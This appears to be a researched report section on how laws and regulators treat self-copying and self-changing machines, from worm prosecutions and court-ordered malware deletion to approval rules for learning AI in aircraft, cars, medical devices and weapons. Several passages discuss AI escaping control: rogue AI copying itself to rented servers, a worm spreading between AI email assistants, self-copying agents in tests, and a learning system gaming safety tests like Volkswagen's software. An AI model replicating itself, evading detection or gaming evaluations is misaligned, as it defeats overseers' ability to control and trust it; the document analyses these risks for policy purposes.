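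In January 2022, Japan's Supreme Court applied both tests in the case of a man whose website used visitors' processors to mine cryptocurrency without notifying them. It found that the code went against their intention but acquitted him, because the slowdown was too small for them to notice and comparable to that caused by advertising. Takara accepts the result but thinks the court underrated the danger of using people's computers in secret. The code did not copy itself, so the court had no reason to consider whether anyone could have recalled it.

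All three laws apply only to acts done without permission, so an AI that rented servers in the ordinary way and copied itself onto them would arguably break no law of the three, however many copies it made. The American law also bars people from suing under it over negligently designed software, which would protect a developer whose carelessness let a system escape.

These laws therefore only partly support the political reading of the prediction. Governments did outlaw most releases of self-copying code, and about 80 countries have joined the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which requires laws of this kind. But governments were protecting property and public trust in computers, and showed little concern about replication itself.

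The U.S. Code exempts lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies from its computer-crime provisions. By most accounts, the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, though neither has admitted it. It targeted one plant but spread to roughly 100,000 computers.

### Who gets caught

Nobody has a reliable count of how many worms have known authors. The most famous worms give a rough estimate of the share, but it is probably too high, because the police try harder when a worm makes headlines.

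| Worm or virus | Year | What happened to its author |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | Convicted; probation |
| Melissa | 1999 | Convicted; 20 months in prison |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Identified; prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Code Red | 2001 | Never identified |
| Slammer | 2003 | Never identified |
| Blaster | 2003 | Never identified, though a teenager went to prison for a modified version |
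| Sasser | 2004 | Convicted; suspended sentence |
| Conficker | 2008 | Nobody convicted |
| Mirai | 2016 | Three men convicted; probation |
| WannaCry | 2017 | US charged a North Korean, who remains free |
| NotPetya | 2017 | US charged Russian military officers, who remain free |

Courts convicted the original creators of four of these eleven worms, and only one of the four cases ended in prison. The student who wrote ILOVEYOU went free because the Philippines, where he lived, had no law against what he had done. It passed one within weeks, too late to apply to him.

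Several worm authors were caught because other people talked. A friend of Morris's let slip his initials to a *New York Times* reporter, and acquaintances of Sasser's author, a German teenager, turned him in after asking about a reward from Microsoft. The threat of prosecution is less of a deterrent to a disciplined criminal group, and almost none to officers following their government's orders.

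The Slammer worm shows how little time there is to intervene. It infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Police could not have stopped it even if they had known its author's name from the start.

### Worms that outlive their owners

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. It still infected millions of Windows computers, and was the most common malware for several years, according to CircleID's *What Are the Internet Domains Connected to the Conficker Botnet?* (2021). Companies and researchers blocked the web addresses it contacted for instructions, and its creators responded by releasing new versions that used far more addresses.

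The size of the infection is uncertain. Researchers usually measure a worm with a *sinkhole*, a server they control that infected machines contact instead of the criminals' server. They count the internet addresses that connect to it, but one address may not represent one infection, according to Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP*. A whole office can share an address, and a single laptop can use several in a week.

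By 2015 Conficker's creators had abandoned it, but researchers at Delft University of Technology estimated that nearly a million machines were still infected. They found no visible effect from the national centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (July 2026) described such old infections deep inside industrial systems, where companies are often monitoring the network for the first time in years and can't simply update the software.

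A worm lasted more than 17 years even though nobody maintained it and a patch had been published for the flaw it used. It survived without evolving because enough owners either never noticed it or had to keep the infected machine running.

Sality is older still, dating from 2003. Infected computers pass instructions to each other, so there is no central server to seize. On 1 September 2026, the US Department of Justice announced an operation against Sality with Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and private companies, according to Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*.

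### Deleting a worm by court order

Police can also remove malware without waiting for the computers' owners to do it. The best-documented example is the clean-up of PlugX, a program that hackers use to control other people's computers and steal information. One version, which the US government says China paid a group of hackers to develop, copied itself onto USB drives, so it could reach computers that were not connected to the internet.

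All copies of that version contacted a single internet address. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe how their French security company, Sekoia, acquired the address for $7 in September 2023. Over six months, infected machines contacted it from about 2.5 million addresses, and between 90,000 and 100,000 still did so every day, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. The hackers had lost control of their worm, but anyone who took over the address could have sent the worm new commands.

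The PlugX malware had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it did no harm, then obtained nine warrants, starting in August 2024, to send it to computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI did not tell the owners beforehand because the hackers might have changed the malware in response, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

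The American clean-up was part of an international operation led by French police and Sekoia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 showed interest in deleting the worm and ten did so. That campaign reached 5,539 addresses. Together with the American total, that is about a tenth of the addresses that had been calling in daily, although the figures come from different dates and don't count quite the same thing. The campaign mostly used the simpler of two methods, which cleaned the computer but not the USB drives plugged into it.

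Governments evidently can get legal authority to delete a replicator from private property, at least when they delete nothing else. But removing PlugX this way relied on its hackers having given it one address to contact and a delete command. Foresight's guidelines similarly called for replicators to depend on broadcast instructions.

### Worms meant to help

The first computer worms were authorised. Around 1980, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto wrote programs that spread to idle computers in the building at night and used them for large calculations. One night they left a small worm running, and in the morning they found about 100 crashed machines. They suspected that a corrupted copy had crashed each computer it reached, and that the worm had then searched for another. They had prepared a message that could stop every copy.

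Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, spread to computers without their owners' permission. It removed the Blaster worm from infected machines, installed Microsoft's patch and was programmed to delete itself in 2004. But its searches for new machines generated so much traffic that they disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and used up most of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps network.

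A copying error caused one of these failures, and too much traffic caused the other. Neither required bad intentions or an intelligent program. They are a reason for a law to cover well-meant releases, as most computer misuse laws in effect do, since good intentions do not make a repair authorised.

### A lawful reserve for digital organisms

Tom Ray, the biologist who created Tierra, wanted to let evolving programs spread across the internet legally. Tierra began in 1990 with a single program of 80 instructions that copied itself, with occasional errors. When Ray described the idea to other artificial life researchers, they urged him to contain it. He therefore ran the programs on a *virtual machine*, a program that imitates a computer. They were written in a language that only the virtual machine could execute, so the real computer treated them as data.

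In the mid-1990s Ray proposed a digital nature reserve. Volunteers around the world would run Tierra in the background, and its self-copying programs would move between their computers in search of idle processor time. He thought many would follow the night around the planet, because that is when people leave their computers unused. He hoped the programs would rapidly become more complex, as animals did half a billion years ago, and that people could then capture useful ones and breed them for practical work.

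Ray and colleagues ran a version on a network of real computers, but it never became the vast reserve he had imagined, and the explosion didn't happen.

This was an ecosystem scenario spread over many owners' computers, and there was no need to ban it. Ray's experiment differed legally from Morris's worm because the owners had consented, so there was no unauthorised access. Any of them could also end their part by closing a program. In practice the virtual machine mattered more, because consent from a thousand volunteers would not have protected anyone else if the creatures could have run outside it. Tierra's creatures were far too simple to look for a flaw in the virtual machine, but a system that can write software might find one.

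### Does the history of malware predict the future of AI?

Boudry calls computer viruses "the closest analogue to feral AIs" and finds their history reassuring. A new virus has an advantage while nobody recognises it, but defenders catch up long before it infects every computer. He expects the same of AI, with obedient systems hunting down the feral ones. A rogue AI could win only by improving itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts.

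He is right about the record so far. NotPetya, probably the most costly worm, did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. WannaCry made English hospitals cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Both attacks were serious, but the internet and the health service survived them.

Some of this was due to restraint or luck. Experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version of Morris's worm could have erased files on the computers it infected. WannaCry slowed down because a British researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, without knowing that this would stop it from spreading. Also, 38 years without a catastrophe is not very long. If the risk were constant at 8% a year, there would still be about a 4% chance of no catastrophe in 38 years, so the record alone can't rule out a risk nearly that high. And parasites sometimes exterminate their hosts. Biologists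 blame a fungal disease, which people helped to spread around the world, for the probable extinction of 90 species of amphibians.

A more basic objection is that malware has hardly evolved by itself. Boudry distinguishes breeding from blind evolution, and malware is bred, because criminals and spies write the new versions and decide what they should do. Conficker, for example, became harder to stop because its authors improved it. Boudry mentions viruses that mutate their own code, but these mostly change their appearance to avoid being recognised by antivirus programs, while their behaviour stays the same.

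There were small exceptions in the 1990s, when viruses in Microsoft Word documents were sometimes copied with errors and still worked, and two in the same document could pick up pieces of each other's code. Antivirus researchers had to catalogue the results as new variants. None of these lineages is known to have developed an important new ability.

Ordinary programs don't evolve easily because a random change usually breaks them. Ray had to design a special language for Tierra so that mutated programs would often still run. Language models may remove this obstacle, because they can rewrite a program in ways that keep it working. The history of malware would then be evidence about replicators that lacked the ability to evolve easily, which is the ability people now worry about.

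In a 2024 laboratory demonstration, researchers showed a worm spreading between AI email assistants. In November 2025 Google described malicious programs that query a language model while they run. One experimental program was designed to have its code rewritten regularly to avoid detection, but Google judged that it could not yet break into anything. Self-copying AI agents, which appeared in tests soon afterwards, are a more direct comparison than these programs.

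Boudry's argument still has some force, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and a capable AI is much harder to hide than a worm. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while a large model takes up many gigabytes. Malware can avoid carrying a model by using a commercial one over the internet, but the company that runs the model can then cut off its access. No company can cut off access to an open-weight model that malware runs on a hijacked server.

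## Aircraft, cars and medical devices: approval rules for machines that keep learning

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices usually approve a particular version of a product, and a maker who alters it in a way that could affect safety must show that the new version is safe too. These regulators rarely forbid a machine explicitly to change itself, but one that rewrites itself in service can't satisfy this rule unless the regulator finds a way to approve changes that nobody has seen yet. Approved AI is therefore nearly always *locked*, meaning it may learn during development but stops changing before it goes into use.

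These rules deal with self-improvement without self-replication. Once regulators approve a type of car, its maker may build a million identical ones, but it generally may not let each car learn something different.

### Aircraft: "learned" and "learning" AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 plan for certifying AI, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, distinguishes "learned" AI, which trains before approval and stays the same in flight, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in the aircraft. The maker of a learned system may record data during flights and use them to train a better version. But each new version must go through safety assurance, which means showing that its risks are acceptable, and this limits how often the maker can update the system.

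That method fails for AI that keeps learning because nobody can examine each version before it flies. The FAA concluded that safety assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which it regards as a research problem. A system might learn something false, or something true at only one airport, and become worse than the version that passed. The FAA thinks it may need new regulations for such systems, for example to monitor their performance continuously or recertify them periodically.

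Even a locked neural network is hard to certify. In conventional avionics, engineers can trace each part of the software to something the aircraft has to do. They can't do this for the thousands of weights in a network, so the FAA expects to need new methods and a great deal of testing. It wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first, such as small drones. Developers have already used machine learning to produce the risk model for ACAS X, the latest standard for systems that warn pilots of a possible collision, but the equipment does not keep learning from near misses once in use.

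The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also started with locked systems. In 2021 NASA researchers wrote that EASA's first guidelines targeted "supervised, off-line learning". In supervised learning, people supply the correct answers, and off-line learning ends before the system enters service. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the concept paper behind its current rulemaking, likewise deals with models that makers freeze before approval.

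EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them, and includes unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns without being told the answers. Unsupervised learning is different from learning in flight, because a maker can finish it before the system is approved. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

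EASA was still writing its rules in 2026, and neither agency had a settled method for approving an aircraft system that learns in service. Both object that they can't check a version that doesn't exist yet. Without an approval method, a maker can't put such a system on an airliner. This has the effect of a ban, although neither agency decided that learning machines were unacceptable in themselves.

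### Cars: every update needs a maker who knows what is in it

UN Regulation 156, which dates from 2020, governs software updates for cars in the EU, Japan and many other countries. An update reaches the road in five steps:

1. The maker sets up a system for managing updates, and an authority inspects and certifies it. The UN text requires the maker to submit this certificate, and a representative vehicle for testing, when it seeks approval for a new type of vehicle.
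2. The maker gives the approved software an identification number, so that inspectors can tell which version a car should have.
3. Before each update, the maker records what will change and assesses whether this affects anything the authority approved.
4. If it does, the maker must get the approval extended or apply for a new one. Otherwise it can go ahead.
5. The maker protects the update from tampering, makes sure that the car can install it safely and informs the owner.

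Many updates therefore need no new approval, but the maker has to know what each one changes. A car that retrained itself would skip the third step, because it would be running the new version before anyone had assessed it.

Regulated car safety systems that use AI do not train incrementally in the field, according to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Retraining produces a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before the maker sends it out under Regulation 156. This is closer to a description of how existing rules apply than to an explicit prohibition. The UN's working group on AI in vehicles does not plan to submit its formal reference document until June 2027, according to a GlobalAutoRegs list of the group's papers.

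On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two parallel texts, because countries belong to different agreements:

- The first is a global technical regulation. China, the EU, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States were among the 12 parties that voted for it, and three others abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries must still bring it into their own law, as the US road safety agency explained in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).
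- The second is a regulation under which authorities approve vehicles. A notice from the UN (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

The new rules rely more on the maker's methods than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The maker must run a safety management system, present a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitor its vehicles on the road. A regulator that judges methods might one day approve a method of learning instead of a finished model, but for now a retrained model still counts as a new version. The guidance on interpreting the rules is a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

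The United States approves cars' emissions before sale, but not their safety. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and the government can order a recall if it finds a defect. American law is therefore more open to a car that learns on the road, at least until the government finds a defect.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The FDA has gone furthest in accommodating devices that change, though Freitas thought it was unlikely ever to approve devices that replicate. The National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance* explains that the agency's usual review was a poor fit for software that modifies itself, because a maker generally had to return to the FDA before making a significant change.

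In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve *predetermined change control plans*, in which a maker describes future changes to a device so that the FDA can authorise them along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) that the plans might be particularly useful for devices "designed to evolve over time". "Evolve" here just means "change". The devices don't reproduce, so they don't contradict Freitas's forecast about replicators.

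A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned modifications, the method for making them and an assessment of their impact. In practice, the process works like this:

1. *The maker describes the changes.* It might say that it will retrain a model on scans from more hospitals to miss fewer strokes. It also has to state whether people or the software itself will carry out the update, and whether all devices will get the same version or each hospital its own.
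2. *The maker writes a protocol.* This specifies where new data will come from, how retraining will work, which tests a new version must pass and how the maker will install it. The test data have to be separate from the training data, and the maker must fix the pass mark beforehand.
3. *The maker assesses the impact.* It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might affect one another.
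4. *The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.* It can ask for a narrower plan or refuse it.
5. *The maker carries out the changes.* If a new version passes every test in the protocol, the maker can release it without another application. If it fails, the maker must keep it out of use and record the failure.

The maker needs a new application if it makes a significant change that the plan does not cover, or if it departs from the protocol. Suppose the FDA has authorised software to find strokes on brain scans of adults. A plan could let the maker retrain the software to detect more strokes, but not to diagnose tumours. The final guidance also added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a professional association for people who work in regulation.

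Congress included a safeguard against gradual drift. Makers often get a device onto the American market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes. This keeps changes that the FDA never examined individually from becoming the standard for the next product.

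By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised plans for dozens of devices, a small share of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices on its public list. None is known to retrain its own model continuously while in use. Makers mostly use the plans to retrain a model themselves, test it and release another locked version.

The iLet, an insulin pump system that the FDA cleared in 2023, comes closer to a learning machine. The patient enters their body weight, and the software then adjusts its dosing to that patient based on glucose readings. Whether this is "continuous learning" depends on the definition. The rule for adapting is fixed, so the FDA could test it, and what the system learns about one patient doesn't affect anyone else's pump.

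### The EU AI Act: changes foreseen and unforeseen

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the requirements on accuracy, human oversight, record-keeping and other matters. For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself.

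A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. The Act defines it as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This closely resembles the FDA's plans, although for a hiring system no outside authority has to approve the description first.

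Another provision concerns *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs. For example, software that ranks job applicants might wrongly mark down people who have changed careers. The employer then hires few of them, so the retraining data contains few career-changers who did well, and retraining reinforces the mistake. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and deal with any loops that remain.

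None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments in 2026 postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. Most systems on the market by then will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives providers another reason not to change them.

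Aircraft and cars fall largely outside this part of the Act, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those products. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the agency's rulemaking, therefore lists responding to the Act as its first objective.

### A model that retrains itself every night

Suppose that a model collects examples all day, retrains on them overnight and is ready with a new version in the morning. Its legal position depends on the product it belongs to:

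| Rules | What the model does | Whether the new version can start work in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| FAA and EASA | Recognises runways for a pilot who is about to land | No. The aircraft keeps the old version until the new one has gone through safety assurance. |
| UN vehicle rules | Detects pedestrians for a self-driving car | No. The maker must first assess the new version and, if it affects an approved function, get the approval extended. |
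| FDA | Flags suspected bleeding on brain scans | Only if an authorised plan covers the change and the new version passes the plan's tests. |
| EU AI Act | Ranks job applicants | Yes, if the provider planned and documented this kind of change in the first assessment and the system still meets the requirements. |

These regimes let the maker retrain a model every night on its own computers but restrict which versions it can install in its products. If each assessment takes three weeks and the maker does one at a time, it can install at most 17 of the year's 365 versions. Most makers can accept this because they can pool the data from every vehicle and train one good model centrally. Like the 1976 ban on releasing engineered organisms, the restriction has so far done industry little harm, so it is weak evidence of what governments would do if a locked product were much less valuable than one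 that learned.

The FDA's route looks the most promising for nightly learning, but it would be hard to write a plan that the FDA could accept. The maker would need correct answers for each day's scans by evening. If those answers came from radiologists who had seen the model's suggestions, they would create a feedback loop like the one in hiring.

Testing every night also gives bad versions many chances to pass. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate version one time in 20, every new version is inadequate, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one passes within 14 nights is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Using the same test scans each time causes a different problem, because the maker will gradually select versions that happen to do well on those scans, with the test filling the breeder's role in a small breeder scenario.

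A plan must also compare each version with a fixed standard. If it allowed each version to be 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the one before, a model updated nightly could lose 10 percentage points of accuracy in 100 nights without failing a check. The AI Act leaves more to the provider, which decides what to write in the documentation and, for a hiring system, checks its own compliance.

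### Why regulators can enforce these rules

Regulators can locate an aircraft's manufacturer and ground the aircraft. The FAA insists that responsibility rests with the designer and developer, never with the AI, and it warns against calling AI a "copilot" partly because the term blurs who is responsible. A company that breaks the rules also loses customers it can't easily replace, because airlines won't buy aircraft they can't legally fly and hospitals have little reason to buy scanners that expose them to lawsuits.

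Companies have still evaded approval rules, sometimes for years. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution properly only during the test. American regulators had approved the emissions of such cars since the 2009 model year. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher road emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and the EPA made the case public in 2015. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

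The software in those cars was locked, and people had written the deception into it. A learning system might learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good test results. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that authorities keep updating and randomising their test scenarios so that makers can't design vehicles for a limited set. It also wants makers to report safety incidents, and regulators to demand more explainability where a vehicle uses self-learning tools.

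Regulators can often undo a release once they know about a problem. In October 2023 a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road and updated the software in all 950 of them. It could update every copy because it owned all the cars and knew where they were.

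Enforcement is weaker when people can get and install the software without a manufacturer. In October 2016 the US road safety agency demanded safety information from Comma.ai, a start-up that planned to sell a $999 kit that would make ordinary cars partly self-driving. In response, its founder, George Hotz, cancelled the kit, and about a month later he published the software for anyone to download. Drivers have installed it in their own cars ever since.

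People with diabetes similarly wrote software that connected glucose sensors to insulin pumps, and shared it online for others to assemble themselves. The FDA warned against unauthorised combinations in 2019, after one gave a patient too much insulin. In January 2023 it cleared a version from the non-profit Tidepool. As with New Zealand's rabbit virus, the authorities gave approval after people were already using the product, but here they reviewed it before legalising it.

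### Agents that nobody has to approve

A general-purpose software agent that books travel, writes code and answers email usually falls outside all of these approval rules, since it is not an aircraft part or a medical device. Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and a developer who offers an agent for general use may not intend any of the listed high-risk purposes. An employer who adapts the agent to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow. A hobbyist who lets the same agent rewrite its own instructions at home has none of those duties.

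The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need an authority's approval before release. The Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military use.

The rules on changes depend on somebody having assessed a first version. An inspector can ask whether a car's software still matches what the authority approved, and the FDA can compare a notified change to a medical device with the original. An agent that edits its own memory and skills may change its behaviour considerably while its weights stay as the developer published them. Since no authority approved the agent in the first place, even a large change doesn't breach an approval.

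## Autonomous weapons: governments regulating their own machines

The government that would have to ban an autonomous weapon also pays for it, decides when to use it, investigates when it kills the wrong person, and can keep much of this secret. Aviation and medical regulators, by contrast, oversee machines that other people make. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty.

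An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses roughly this definition. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the weapon works from a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and strikes when its sensors detect a match. It doesn't need AI. Landmines qualify, as do some of the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. A drone doesn't qualify if it only steers itself or locks on to a target a person has chosen.

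### Why learning is a separate worry

The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC argues that whoever activates it must therefore judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. That is possible only if the weapon keeps working as it did in testing.

Suppose a drone hunts for radar vehicles, and the enemy puts out decoys. If the drone learns in flight that real radars usually have trucks parked beside them, it might start attacking trucks, even though the lawyers who reviewed it and the commander who launched it had approved a drone that attacks radars.

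The ICRC concludes that a weapon whose functioning can change in this way after an attack begins would probably be "indiscriminate by nature", meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The laws of war already forbid such weapons. The ICRC also thinks a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or attacks targets, much as a carmaker must assess a retrained model before installing it.

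### The proposed ban and the UN draft

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, proposes wording for the ban on unpredictable weapons. A user would have to be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, including what will trigger it, and also to predict and limit its effects. States could not develop, stockpile, transfer or use a weapon that failed either test, so the ban would cover building as well as release.

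Read strictly, the proposal would exclude many locked systems as well as those that learn in the field, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network recognises a tank. In 2023 the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General jointly described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software", which is too sweeping because testers can measure how often a locked network makes mistakes in given conditions. Those measurements may soon become obsolete if the network keeps learning. Armies want locked target recognition, so treating locked and learning systems alike gives them a reason to reject the whole ban.

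The UN's draft is narrower. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) wrote it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which records provisional agreement as of 18 December 2025, has four passages that bear on machines that change:

- It prohibits the use of these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require.
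- States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".
- States should ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself.
- States should review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets.

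Only the first is a flat prohibition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants at a January 2026 consultation were uneasy about the word "significantly", and a few pointed out that AI systems are continuously updated. A hundred updates could each be insignificant and still add up to a different weapon. The draft also doesn't define "mission parameters". If these are the type of target, the area and the duration, a drone could change what it recognizes as a tank without modifying any of them.

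The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. A United Nations transcript of the last day shows that some governments thought they were conceding little. Turkey stated for the record that the clause on mission parameters still allows a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person has authorised, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. The chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A law on self-copying AI could usefully adopt the same test, so that a developer could not escape it by saying that nobody meant the system to copy itself.

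### The Pentagon's permit system

The US Department of Defense regulates its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify which levels are appropriate. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

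The US Defense Department reviews its own autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most new ones twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Under the directive, a weapon whose operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, must be tested again to show that it is still safe and works as intended. A drone can't be retested in the middle of a battle, so the rule in practice excludes continuous learning without forbidding it. But the department can rewrite the directive at any time, and outsiders rarely find out what the reviewers approved.

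### Large majorities and a veto

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a new resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

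These majorities are less impressive than they look, because the resolutions encouraged talks but were not binding. A government could vote for them and still buy whatever weapons it wanted.

The CCW could produce a binding treaty, but it decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the best opportunity in years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

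Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the account is detailed:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main passages in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. During Friday night the planned "protocol" became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.
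3. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
4. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and governments will decide only then whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

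The outcome suggests that governments won't readily restrict their own weapons. Russia and the United States refused a new text that other countries could hold them to, but this doesn't show that either wants weapons that rewrite themselves. Both say that the existing laws of war are enough, and those laws prohibit indiscriminate weapons.

The United States and China have also discussed the subject directly. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written summary.

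Even if Bessent described the 2026 agreement accurately, it may not rule out much. A person who launches a drone and lets it choose targets for six hours has been involved in a military decision. The ICRC also holds that a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon.

### Does military advantage defeat any ban?

Governments have successfully banned some weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites lasers designed to blind people, which a CCW protocol prohibited in 1995 before their use became widespread. The ICRC's 2025 paper adds certain exploding bullets, which governments renounced in 1868, and says that full compliance was possible in both cases because nobody had yet fielded the weapons. Armies also kept their other lasers and explosives, so these bans, like the 1976 ban on releasing engineered organisms,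 required very little sacrifice.

Landmines were already in wide use when most governments agreed by treaty to ban the anti-personnel kind in 1997. The number of victims fell greatly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines and left the treaty in 2025 and 2026.

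Biological weapons are a better comparison with evolving AI, since many of them reproduce and mutate. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, saying that they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Freitas's prediction assumes a similar reason. The decision was easier because the country had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones as a deterrent. Most countries have since joined a 1972 convention that prohibits developing or stockpiling them.

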